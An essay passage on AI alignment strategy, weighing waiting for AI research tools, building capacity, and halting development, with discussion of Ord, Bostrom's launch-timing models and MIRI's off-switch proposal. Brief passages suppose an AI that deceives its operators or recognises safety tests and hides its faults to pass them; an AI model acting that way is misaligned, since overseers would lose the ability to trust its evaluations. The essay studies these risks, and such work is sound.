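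Alignment research is probably more like the work at Google DeepMind than like a list of open problems in mathematics. Much of it is deciding what to test and what a result means. If AI research in general still needs people, this part of it will presumably need people who understand alignment.

### Checking the answer

The mathematical results also depend on reliable checking, which most safety research lacks. When someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a computer can check every step. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. That is a good success rate if the right answers are easy to tell from the wrong ones. But suppose there were 4,000 arguments that a new AI system is safe, and 372 were sound but nobody could tell which. A company that picked one at random would probably pick an unsound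 one, and it might well pick the most convenient one instead.

Even in mathematics, the computer checks only part of what matters. About 42% of the October results came with complete Lean certificates, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that match takes human judgement, but is usually manageable for a mathematical problem. It is most of the difficulty for a claim such as "this system will not deceive its operators once it has the power to do so". Nobody has a formal statement that captures that claim, and testing it by handing over the power would be reckless.

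Having AI systems argue against each other doesn't solve this problem. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired while at OpenAI, ran debates between people about the answers to physics problems, in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The dishonest debater could win by building a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could then ask where it was. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the field has no good solution. He expects, but isn't certain, that any scalable oversight method will have the same problem if developers push it past the point where people can supervise reliably.

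His own organisation is trying to turn more of the problem into mathematics. A researcher can write down a simplified model of a superintelligent system and ask whether a given training method would keep it honest. AI systems can then search for proofs, which a computer can check, and Irving thinks this makes theory easier to automate than experiments. This is a sensible use of the new tools, and learning that a method fails even in a simplified model could be useful. But nobody can yet prove, even in such a model, that any method now in use would work at scale. Any proof would also apply only to the model, and people would have to judge whether a real system was similar enough.

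### When the tool is also the danger

Waiting for better tools may be riskier in alignment than in other fields, because the tool people are waiting for is an AI capable enough to do difficult research. Such an AI may already be dangerous, or only slightly less capable than one that is. By contrast, a better wind tunnel did not make the wind stronger at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and an unsolved problem does not endanger a mathematician who waits for a better theorem prover.

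In 2011, Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that an advice-giving AGI would be "an enormously dangerous entity", chiefly because a greedy owner could use it to take over the world. Tallinn pointed out that someone could also turn the AGI into an agent by adding a simple program that queried it for the best next action and carried out the answer. Karnofsky thought that was probably true.

Waiting can therefore succeed only in the period after AI becomes useful for safety research and before it becomes too dangerous to use. Suppose that at today's pace this period would last *g* years, and that *n* researchers work on safety throughout. If AI makes research on capabilities *c* times faster, the period shrinks to *g*/*c* years. If AI also makes each safety researcher *a* times as productive, the total safety work done in the period, measured in today's researcher-years, is

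*n* × *g* × *a*/*c*.

So the benefit of the tools depends on the ratio *a*/*c*. If AI speeds up both kinds of research tenfold, people do no more safety work before the danger arrives than they would have without the speed-up, and they do it in a tenth of the time, with less opportunity to notice mistakes.

One reason to fear that the ratio will be below one is that developers can measure many capabilities with automatic tests, and AI makes the fastest progress where it can check results. Irving's bet on theory is an attempt to raise *a* by moving safety research toward work whose results AI can also check. Google's October finding suggests that *c* was still close to one there, which would be good news if it lasted. A government or a group of companies could also lower *c* by agreeing to slow down, and Irving thinks they should already have done so.

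Developers who use these tools also have less room for error than in most research. Reed notes in his summary of the interview that when a capabilities experiment produces a weak model, the developers notice and try again, whereas a sufficiently serious alignment failure may be irreversible. A company that hands its alignment research to a model with hidden faults may not discover them until they appear in the model's successors.

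### When waiting is right

The engineers at Tacoma had good reason to wait after the bridge collapsed in November 1940. Nobody was at risk on it any longer, and the tests had no deadline. Before anyone began to build the replacement, the engineers could safely check a design by watching a model of it in a wind tunnel. Waiting is right when the harm is not due soon, the tools will arrive before it, and people can tell whether the answers they get from the tools are correct. In September 1940 the bridge was carrying traffic, so the first condition was not met, and that alone made waiting a mistake.

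Only some alignment problems meet these conditions. A well-posed mathematical question about a training method is a good candidate for waiting, since next year's model may answer it for a few hundred dollars and a computer can check the proof. A researcher with such a question could reasonably set it aside and work on something the model will not provide. But there is no agreed test for the larger question of whether a real system would stay safe once it surpassed its supervisors, and if Irving's best guess about timing is right, researchers have two or three years to find one. An AI system could help with the search, but somebody would still have to judge whether a proposed test was good.

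## The case for building capacity now

The simplest argument for building capacity now is that it takes years to train someone to judge whether a safety test is any good, so the training has to start before there is a test to judge. People who make this argument agree that nobody is ready to solve the problem, and they see that as a reason to start preparing.

Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives the example of a person who knows no Portuguese. She can't speak it fluently today, however hard she tries, but she may be able to in a few years if she studies. Her friends might disagree about whether she should start with a grammar book or move to Lisbon and learn by making mistakes. Similarly, some people who want to build capacity for a safety problem would train, organise and raise money first, while others think ability comes mainly from attempting the problem.

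### What there is to build

Trained people matter most, because every other kind of capacity needs them. One good researcher can work for decades and teach others, but training is slow. Even with unlimited money, a student who starts a five-year doctorate today will be no help with a hazard due in three years.

Concepts change which questions people can ask. Yudkowsky could not see what was wrong with his 1997 AI design until he had the concept of an optimisation process, and then he saw it quickly. Concepts are also easy to pass on, so one person's discovery can help a whole field within months.

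Instruments let people learn from small failures what they would otherwise learn from serious ones. Farquharson, for example, could watch model bridge decks twist in a wind tunnel without destroying a real bridge.

Institutions preserve what people have learned and let them act together. Bridge designers in the 1930s lacked that preserved knowledge. Finch found that their profession had once known what wind could do and had forgotten it. Acting together matters when a harm comes from many uncoordinated actions, as smog comes from thousands of cars, and no individual can prevent it alone. Kahn, in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that people in this position have a duty to work towards bodies that can prevent such harms reliably, fairly and efficiently. A body with the power to halt AI development would be capacity of this kind.

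Money is the most flexible kind of capacity because it can pay for any of the others, but building them takes time. The wind tests that followed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 might have saved the bridge if someone had paid for them a few years earlier, but the same money spent in the week before the collapse would have come too late to help.

### A duty to become able

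Philosophers use the phrase "'ought' implies 'can'" for the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If nobody can solve a safety problem, the principle seems to imply that nobody has a duty to solve it and nobody does wrong by leaving it unsolved.

Vranas (2007) opens *I Ought, Therefore I Can* with an argument between a professor and a student who has three minutes left to hand in a paper but went to the movies the night before instead of writing it. The professor says the obligation still stands, because otherwise people could escape any duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. The student finds it absurd to demand a paper that can't be written in time. Both have a point, but even if the student is right about the last three minutes, the student could have written the paper the night before. An institution that does nothing about a hazard for ten years and then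 says it can't address it is in a similar position.

In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) turns this thought into a general account. Some constraints are hard, such as the laws of logic and physics, and a duty that conflicts with one of them is void. Others are soft, such as a country's culture, economy or political institutions. Soft constraints make success less likely, but people can change them over time. When a soft constraint stands in the way, people may have what Gilabert calls a dynamic duty to change their circumstances so that they can later do what they cannot do now. The matching power is the extent to which people can choose, in their present circumstances, whether to become more able. For example, workers without the vote campaigned to get it, then used it to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces.

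Gilabert also counts ignorance as a soft constraint, one that people may have a dynamic duty to overcome. This usually applies to unsolved safety problems, where people mainly lack knowledge.

In *Reasons and Abilities*, Gardner (2013) argues from reasons rather than duties. A wheelchair user who can't get through the door of a bus still has a reason to travel by bus. If her inability cancelled that reason, she would have no reason to campaign for wider doors either, since the purpose of the campaign is to let her travel. She has no reason, for now, to try pushing her wheelchair through a door that is too narrow, but she does have a reason to gain the ability to board. Someone who has no line of attack on a safety problem can reason the same way. Direct work may be futile this year, but they still have a reason to do work that would make it less futile.

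One worry is that a duty to build capacity could require anything. Hardly anyone can perform heart surgery or end poverty, but most people could become slightly more able to. If inability is no excuse, they might seem to have a duty to acquire every skill they lack.

The hard constraints rule out some of these demands. Gardner thinks nobody has a reason to leap over the stars, because no conceivable human being could do it. If aligning a superintelligence turned out to be impossible in that sense, nobody would have a duty to become able to do it, though there might still be a duty to find out whether it is possible.

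Gilabert limits the duty further by weighing each step's likely results. He imagines people at a starting point P who can move to either Q or S. S is better than Q in itself, but the best outcome, R, can be reached only from Q. A political party faces this choice if it can either win the coming election as the junior partner in a coalition (S), or stay out and grow (Q) so that it can lead a coalition after the next one (R). Moving to Q is sometimes right, but R may be unlikely even from there, the move may violate somebody's rights, or it may lead to a catastrophe instead. People may also get stuck at Q, because arrangements meant to be temporary often perpetuate themselves. In *Response to my Critics*, Gilabert (2013) adds that the burden on the people who bear a duty also counts.

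His example there is Thaddeus Stevens, a member of Congress who wanted full political equality for Black Americans. Stevens stopped pressing for it while the Thirteenth Amendment was up for a vote, because he risked losing the abolition of slavery as well. But the amendment also gave Congress the power to enforce it by legislation, which potentially opened the way to further reform.

The political theorist David Wiens has objected that money, time and motivation are finite, so people may be unable to reach two goals together even if they could reach either one alone. Silva replies that one should first ask whether a particular agent can reach a particular goal, and only then which combination of goals to pursue. This answers the objection to the definition of feasibility, but Wiens's point still fully applies at the second stage, when somebody has to decide whether to spend a career on AI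 safety or on malaria. Other claims on that person's time can outweigh a dynamic duty.

Silva's reply does help show who bears the duty, because agents' resources differ so much. A United States senator can improve a healthcare bill's chances by voting for it, while a group of volunteers would have to campaign for years to have the same effect. Dynamic duties therefore fall most heavily on those who can change the circumstances easily. In AI, these are governments, large funders and AI companies, much more than the average citizen.

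Another objection is that nobody can see far enough ahead to know which steps will help. Silva accepts this for projects that take several centuries, but not for those that take decades. One way around this problem is a "sunrise" law. Legislators pass it now, but it takes effect many years later, when the people who would have fought it have less to lose. Such a law does not depend on a detailed forecast, as long as later legislators find it hard to repeal.

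The argument for dynamic duties applies best to people who cannot stop the dangerous activity themselves. It applies less well to a company that cannot make its product safe, because the company can still choose not to sell it.

The argument also assumes there is time to build capacity. Gilabert describes a man whose son will die unless he draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack in a single draw. His chance is only 1 in 52, but he clearly ought to draw a card. When the stakes are high enough and there is no time left to build capacity, an attempt that will probably fail is still better than none.

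### When each kind of work pays

Whether to build capacity thus depends partly on timing. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord identified five factors that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or how best to deal with it. This nearsightedness is a reason to work later. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but if she had waited, she would have known better what to work on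 and been less exposed to bad luck.

Course setting is a reason to work early, because a field heading in the wrong direction wastes more work the longer it takes to turn. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists. He counted his own essay as course setting because it tried to redirect other people's work.

Self-improvement is also more useful when done early. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. Ord also counts better time management and political influence as self-improvement, along with anything that makes an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse. He includes only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

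Growth, which means using work now to get more work later, can favour an early start by a much larger margin. Ord's simplest example is money in a bank or the stock market, which earns a few percent a year after inflation and so buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can produce much faster growth, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought the number of people could grow by a double-digit percentage each year until the cause had reached everyone who was easy to interest, and that one early hour of recruiting "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later.

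After that, growth levels off. For a cause that will spend most of its life on the plateau, Ord suggests thinking of growth as self-improvement. For example, an organisation that could raise $10,000 a year might become able to raise $1,000,000 a year and then stay at that level. He also warns against growing as fast as possible, because the movement could lose its focus, change its values or fall apart.

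Serial depth is the only one of the five factors that favours starting direct work early. Some research has to be done in stages, just as a skyscraper has to be built one storey at a time. Adding people at the last moment doesn't help much, because most of them would have to wait for the earlier stages to be finished. Ord was least certain of this factor. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how much sooner research on a deep problem would have to begin.

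Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leave most of the direct research for later. Nearsightedness least affects general-purpose resources such as money, influence and committed supporters, because people can redirect them when they learn more. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. These are guesses, not results of a model, though he hoped others would build one. The break-even point between capacity and direct work depends on both the date and the difficulty of the problem.

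His advice also depended on how much time was left. He relied on a recent survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. For one hour to become a hundred, it would have to compound at a steady rate of about 20% a year for 25 years, or 14% a year for 35 years. At 20% a year, one hour becomes about 1.7 hours after three years.

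The argument from growth loses most of its force for anyone who shares Irving's best guess that AI will surpass its human supervisors within two or three years. The argument from nearsightedness is weaker too, because researchers can now study systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Ord's framework therefore supports direct work much more strongly in 2026 than it did in 2014. He expected a shift like this, and wrote that the best career advice might move over the decades from building a movement, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Someone who expects AI to take another 20 years to surpass its supervisors still has reason to follow his original advice.

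In 2026, a curator at the EA Forum brought back the site's copy of the Global Priorities Project essay and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and community since it was written. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and influence that big problems demand, and had repeatedly drained resources from activities that were growing well. Another leaned towards growth, largely because they thought people who expect dangerous AI soon had too much influence over the discussion. A few comments don't settle the question, but the second illustrates how people who agree with Ord's reasoning can still disagree about what to do because they expect dangerous AI at different times.

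### Answers that have to come early

Nick Bostrom gives similar advice for a different reason in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 29*. He argues that the value of a discovery lies in having the answer sooner. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2020 that somebody else would have proved in 2040, the benefit is 20 years of having the proof. For much of mathematics and philosophy, little depends on those 20 years. Bostrom adds that later people or machines would probably be better equipped for such questions, and in mathematics they now are. An answer to a safety problem, however, can be worth a great deal before the harm occurs and almost nothing afterwards.

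So problems with a deadline come first. But a deadline doesn't make a problem tractable, and Bostrom set two further conditions. The work should be good in many possible futures and on many moral views, and extra effort should make a real difference to the result. He thought strategic analysis and capacity building did well on both.

He used "strategic analysis" to mean above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could overturn a plan, for example by showing that a measure everyone favours does harm. In building capacity, he gave most weight to a base of able supporters who take the future seriously, including well-informed donors, because they can respond to whatever the analysis reveals. He also wanted the field to develop a healthy culture while it was still small enough to shape, so that its members would notice a new argument, pass it on and change course if it was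 sound. He listed technical safety research further down, among other things that might be worthwhile.

One member of the reading group questioned the preference for work that is good in many scenarios. If another project has a higher expected value, the member argued, choosing the safer-looking one seems to reflect only discomfort with uncertainty. The same member offered a better defence of the preference. People tend to overrate the benefits of their own projects and underrate the harms, so a project that looks good on only one set of assumptions is probably worse than it seems. That is plausible for a young field whose members are mostly enthusiasts. It is less clear that capacity building is good in many scenarios, since it can also speed up the hazard.

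Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, rejected the whole programme. In an interview that the reading group discussed, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now. His timescale now looks too long, but his point about method was reasonable, because in 2014 it was hard to do technical safety research on systems that nobody knew how to build.

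Another reader gave the best answer to Ng. Overcrowding on Mars would be easy to see, so people would know when to start working on it. The moment when technical work on AI safety becomes possible might be much less obvious, and might come too late. The reader proposed that sceptics name a starting point in advance, such as an AI passing some test of humanlike performance, or experts predicting human-level AI within a given number of years. A sceptic could accept this while giving up almost nothing. But it would only work if somebody was watching for the signal and there were people able to start when it came, so even those who agree with Ng have a reason to build a little capacity.

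### Learning by attempting

*Superintelligence* and Ord's essay both put direct research second, whereas MIRI had put it first. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of a meeting in which Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about what the institute was doing. Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with the problem, so the institute should gather people who could map the theoretical obstacles, and should find the money to pay them.

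Muehlhauser had more varied reasons for moving the institute's focus to technical research at the start of 2013. For most of its history the institute had worked on strategy, community building and training in rational thinking, but by then other groups had taken over much of that work. He also expected technical research to build capacity better, because it attracted more able people than strategy did and got more attention from universities. And he thought that only people trying to design a safe system could answer some of the strategic questions, such as how many of the designs close to a good AI would be worse than an AI that simply wiped everyone out.

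Ord partly agreed. He accepted that some early research might be needed to find out whether a risk was credible, to give the subject academic standing, and to hold together a movement that would otherwise have nothing concrete to discuss. In each case he valued the research for its effect on later work rather than for its results. Muehlhauser made the stronger claim that trying to solve a problem teaches things that no amount of preparation can.

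Most ideas in a new field are wrong, and a solution usually contains small pieces of many ideas that failed. A failed attempt can also show exactly where the difficulty lies. Beth Barnes's debate experiments were useful without solving the problem, because they showed that any similar method has to cope with long arguments whose flaws nobody can find. But people can learn from an attempt only if they can tell that it failed and can withstand the consequences. Debates about physics problems met both conditions. The Tacoma bridge met only the first, because it was open to traffic.

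Direct attempts also help people judge whether a problem is solvable. Someone who assumes it is impossible has no reason to study it, and so never acquires the knowledge that might change their mind. Their opinion can go unchanged and untested for decades, and Yudkowsky's did for several years in the late 1990s. This is a reason to discount confident pessimism from people who have never worked on a problem. Optimism from people who have stayed in a field for 20 years should be discounted too, because they are mostly those who thought it promising and, like the members of Weinberg's expert panels, they have careers to protect. The most informative opinions probably come from people who made a serious attempt and would lose nothing by reporting that the problem was hopeless.

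Preparation is also limited because teachers can only pass on methods that somebody already has. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes several levels of effort, starting with the wish to become stronger by always improving on one's earlier failures. Above this are a desperate effort, made as if one's own life were at stake, and then an extraordinary effort, in which people try methods outside their training and accept the risks. If no existing method solves the problem, even students from a very good training programme will have to find part of the solution by trying something new.

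Even if capacity is worth building, some attempts may be poor training. Steinhardt doubted that the institute was attracting the right people, since different problems call for different skills and mathematicians might not have the ones that mattered most. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how early safety has to enter an AI's design. In his view, the more technical safety research people do, the later someone can add the results to a system. If safety has to be there from the beginning, less research is needed but far more work goes into persuading developers. The sort of capacity worth building therefore depends on how early safety has to be added, a technical question that nobody had settled.

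Steinhardt's doubts hold up fairly well. Companies built powerful AI largely without the institute's theory, so its researchers had been practising on a different problem from the one that arose. They presumably learned a good deal that carried over, but direct attempts risk the nearsightedness Ord described. That risk is smaller now that researchers can attempt the problem on real systems.

### How capacity goes to waste

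The problem with the argument from growth is that it can be just as persuasive next year. If another year of recruitment will add more direct work later than it displaces now, it seems best to put off direct work for a year, but the same calculation may then give the same answer. Meanwhile, the movement fills up with people who are good at recruiting and fundraising and will find it hard to switch to other work. This is Gilabert's worry about getting stuck at Q. A movement could grow this way for 20 years and then face the hazard with plenty of money but nobody who understands the problem.

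Ord's plan avoids this only if somebody makes the switch when the time comes. Naming a date or a signal in advance, as the reader proposed to Ng, helps. Keeping some people on direct work throughout, even when the growth figures favour recruitment, probably helps more. Newcomers can learn from their work, and they are the most likely to notice when the problem has become easier to work on.

Capacity can also drift towards whatever is easy to measure. A funder can quickly count graduates, papers and dollars, but may need years to find out whether anybody understands the hazard better. Suppose a foundation pays for 200 researchers a year and renews its grants according to how much they publish. The researchers then have good reason to choose questions that produce a paper within the year. This bias is particularly bad for alignment because there is no agreed test for its central question, whether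 a system would stay safe after surpassing its supervisors. The funder's counts could rise every year without any progress on that question.

Building capacity fails most seriously when it brings the hazard closer. People who understand AI well enough to make it safe can usually also make it more powerful, and companies will pay them to. Safety research can also bring the hazard closer. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which brings in money for the next model. Such work may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

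The history of the field gives some grounds for concern, because Legg, Karnofsky and Amodei all took part in the early arguments about safety and then went on to companies that build some of the most powerful AI systems. Those arguments may not have sped anything up, since such able people might have built AI anyway. Careful developers also arguably do more good at the front of the field than outside it. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google, according to the interview in *Superintelligence 29*. But a community that forms to worry about a technology is also a good place to recruit people to build it, and anyone who funds the community's growth should count that as a drawback.

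Real capacity should let people do something they couldn't do before, in a form that an outsider can check. Wind-tunnel tests of bridge decks met this standard by the time the second Tacoma bridge opened. AI researchers could run a comparable exercise in which one team hides a fault in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. If researchers this year find such faults no faster than researchers did three years ago, the field has grown without becoming more capable.

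It is also a good sign when a programme abandons some lines of research. Anyone learning about a hard problem will find that some ideas don't work, so a programme that has never abandoned one is probably not learning much. Another test is whether researchers can adapt when the hazard changes. If a new kind of system appears, those with general skills and a sound grasp of the problem can shift their work to it, while those who have mastered only one technique may have to start again.

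A useful test for research that might speed up the hazard is whether a company with no interest in safety would pay for it. If so, the work will probably get done anyway, and its main effect may be on the product. Doing work that would have been done anyway is one of the ways Ord's imaginary researcher wasted her decade. Money meant for safety does more where no company has a commercial reason to fund the work.

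## The case for holding back the dangerous activity until the problem is solved

The engineers at Tacoma urgently needed to steady the bridge only because people were driving across it. If the toll authority had closed the road in September 1940, the deck would have gone on moving and might still have fallen in November, but with no traffic on it. The same reasoning applies to any hazard that people create by choice. If a solution is necessary only because of an activity, the activity can wait until the solution exists. (Nobody can postpone an earthquake, so the argument has no force there.)

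Holding back removes the deadline but doesn't make the problem any easier. Someone still has to solve it, or society has to give up the activity for good. Anyone who proposes holding back therefore has to explain who will work on the problem in the meantime and how to stop others from going ahead.

### MIRI's call for a halt

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute would put policy and communications ahead of research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better, had good grounds for confidence in that understanding, and could keep the systems away from malicious or careless users.

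Two changes of mind led to this. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because its own main research programme had largely failed and partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. MIRI had also found that the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

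The strategy depends heavily on the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time. One commenter who defended it admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention without this premise. Another reader doubted the premise, guessing that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search, and alignment might look hopeless for a similar reason. This is a good argument for more research but not against a halt, which would give those researchers more time. Still, someone who expects a solution within five years has less reason to accept the drawbacks of a worldwide ban.

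In the same document, MIRI published a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, who thought research was still the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted MIRI to do technical work that regulators could use, such as determining which measurements a safety standard should be based on. Thiergart expected more from persuading government advisers and AI companies with experimental evidence than from making philosophical arguments to the public, and did not count on much regulatory success within one to three years. That forecast looks sound so far, since nearly three years later there is no worldwide halt and the companies are arguing about which measurement to use.

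### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

A footnote to the strategy gives one answer to who would solve alignment during a halt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, thought that humanity should not attempt it at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, and then have the smarter humans solve alignment. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope that unenhanced researchers could solve it.

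Soares had also suggested enhancement as a substitute for building AGI from scratch. Regulators might never be able to tell when AI had become safe enough to continue, but it is much easier to tell whether an enhancement has worked, and enhancement carries far lower risks. The institute did not want a permanent ban and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

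The idea of pursuing human enhancement predates the proposal for a halt. In a message from December 2002, which a reader quoted under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations pursue enhancement and offered them his ideas, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year and deal with the legal obstacles. He was working on AI instead because nobody was paying enough attention to enhancement and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. Enhancement was too slow to meet the deadline this created, which a halt would remove.

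The halt would have to be long. Children born with improved genes would need more than twenty years to grow up and train, and nobody can yet copy a human brain into a computer. Smarter people could also build dangerous AI faster if the halt broke down. They would still have to decide when an AI was safe, though they would presumably be better judges than we are.

### What an off switch consists of

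If governments were unwilling to halt AI development, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the institute's Technical Governance Team, defines the switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting development on demand. Governments would have to be able to monitor the most advanced AI development, evaluate how dangerous it was, and enforce restrictions.

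The technical part relies on computer chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so a large project is fairly visible. Governments could track the chips, control their supply and check how they are being used. They would also need agreements authorising a shutdown, and emergency plans for officials and companies to follow when one began. Much of this is still to be worked out. The team lists about 400 research questions across all its scenarios, including how much computing governments would have to monitor after a halt and whether chip controls could sustain a long one.

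Building an off switch for AI development creates the capacity to delay it but commits nobody to doing so. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore agree to build one. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* reported this statement with approval.

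The team compares a halt with three other courses. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the light-touch scenario, companies carry on much as they do now. In the sabotage scenario, countries slow each other's projects by threatening to attack them. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a harmful regime, such as a stable global dictatorship.

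| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of people who already favoured a halt. They also apply to a halt that governments have already put in place, and the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately as a drawback. A fairer comparison would include halts that governments attempt but fail to enforce. By mid-2026 MIRI was still describing the halt as the only one of the four without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe, and it had published a sample treaty to show how governments could bring it about.

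### The rival who does not wait

Legg objected in 2008 that somebody else would probably build the first powerful AI before the safety work was finished, and this objection applies just as much to holding back. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that "there is no point in getting there faster" if you can't tell whether your plan will turn out well. Beating a dangerous rival helps only if you can offer something better. Nesov conceded that work on AGI designs might produce an insight needed for safety. He thought researchers could study such designs to find it, as they might study statistics, but not in a genuine attempt to build the machine, and he warned that even studying them was dangerous.

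The reply is right about a plan that is certain to fail, but it is less convincing when every plan is a gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company could build a superintelligence with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it took ten years, or 40% if it rushed. A careless rival will finish in three years with a 60% risk. If the careful company holds back alone, the rival finishes first and the risk is 60%. If the careful company rushes and wins, the risk is 40%, so racing is better than holding back alone. But if both hold back until the careful company is ready, the risk is only 10%.

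Legg's objection is therefore a good argument against holding back alone, but it also supports holding back together, which is why MIRI asks for an agreement between governments. The calculation is also easy to abuse, because every company can think of itself as the careful one. If two companies each put their own risk at 40% and the other's at 60%, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong.

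### What a delay costs

Holding back also means going without the activity's benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues that the benefits of superintelligence could include saving most people's lives. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, whose 2025 book calls for a ban of unlimited duration, though they do seem to want superintelligence eventually and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

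His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

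(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as *x* is below about 97%. The result depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's next model, a person dies with a yearly hazard *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk *P* that a launch would kill everyone falls at a steady proportional rate *r* as safety research advances. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should keep waiting as long as

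*rP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*).

The left side is the risk removed by another year of safety work, plus a small term for the value of living through that year. The right side is the chance of dying during the year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. So, if waiting is worthwhile at all, it should stop when the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for a starting risk of 50%, and the remaining risk at launch, calculated from the formula.

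| Yearly fall in risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | After about 12 months | 0.5% |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is fast, a short wait removes nearly all the risk. If it is slow, waiting barely reduces the risk, and people go on dying in the meantime. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes. Never launching is best only when the starting risk is 99% and there is no safety progress.

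The top row of the table, for 1% progress, matters most for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. MIRI treats slow progress as a reason to stop AI development, but in this model it is a reason to go ahead despite the risk. That result is the least stable in the table. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best wait at 1% progress rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it drops back to zero. At 50% progress, the same changes leave the wait between three and four years. The best wait is therefore fairly stable under these changes only when the safety problem is tractable.

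Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or, in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But this assumes that researchers can find out how dangerous the system is by examining it. In the version of his model that includes safety tests, a system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. A system that recognised the tests and hid its faults could pass all of them, and the pause would then mostly add false confidence.

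### If future people count

All these calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom says so, leaves other perspectives for later work, and does not claim that his models settle any policy. He acknowledges that existing people may care about future generations. Anyone who does will weigh extinction much more heavily, because it would prevent every later life as well as ending the present ones, whereas a delay harms only the people who die in the meantime.

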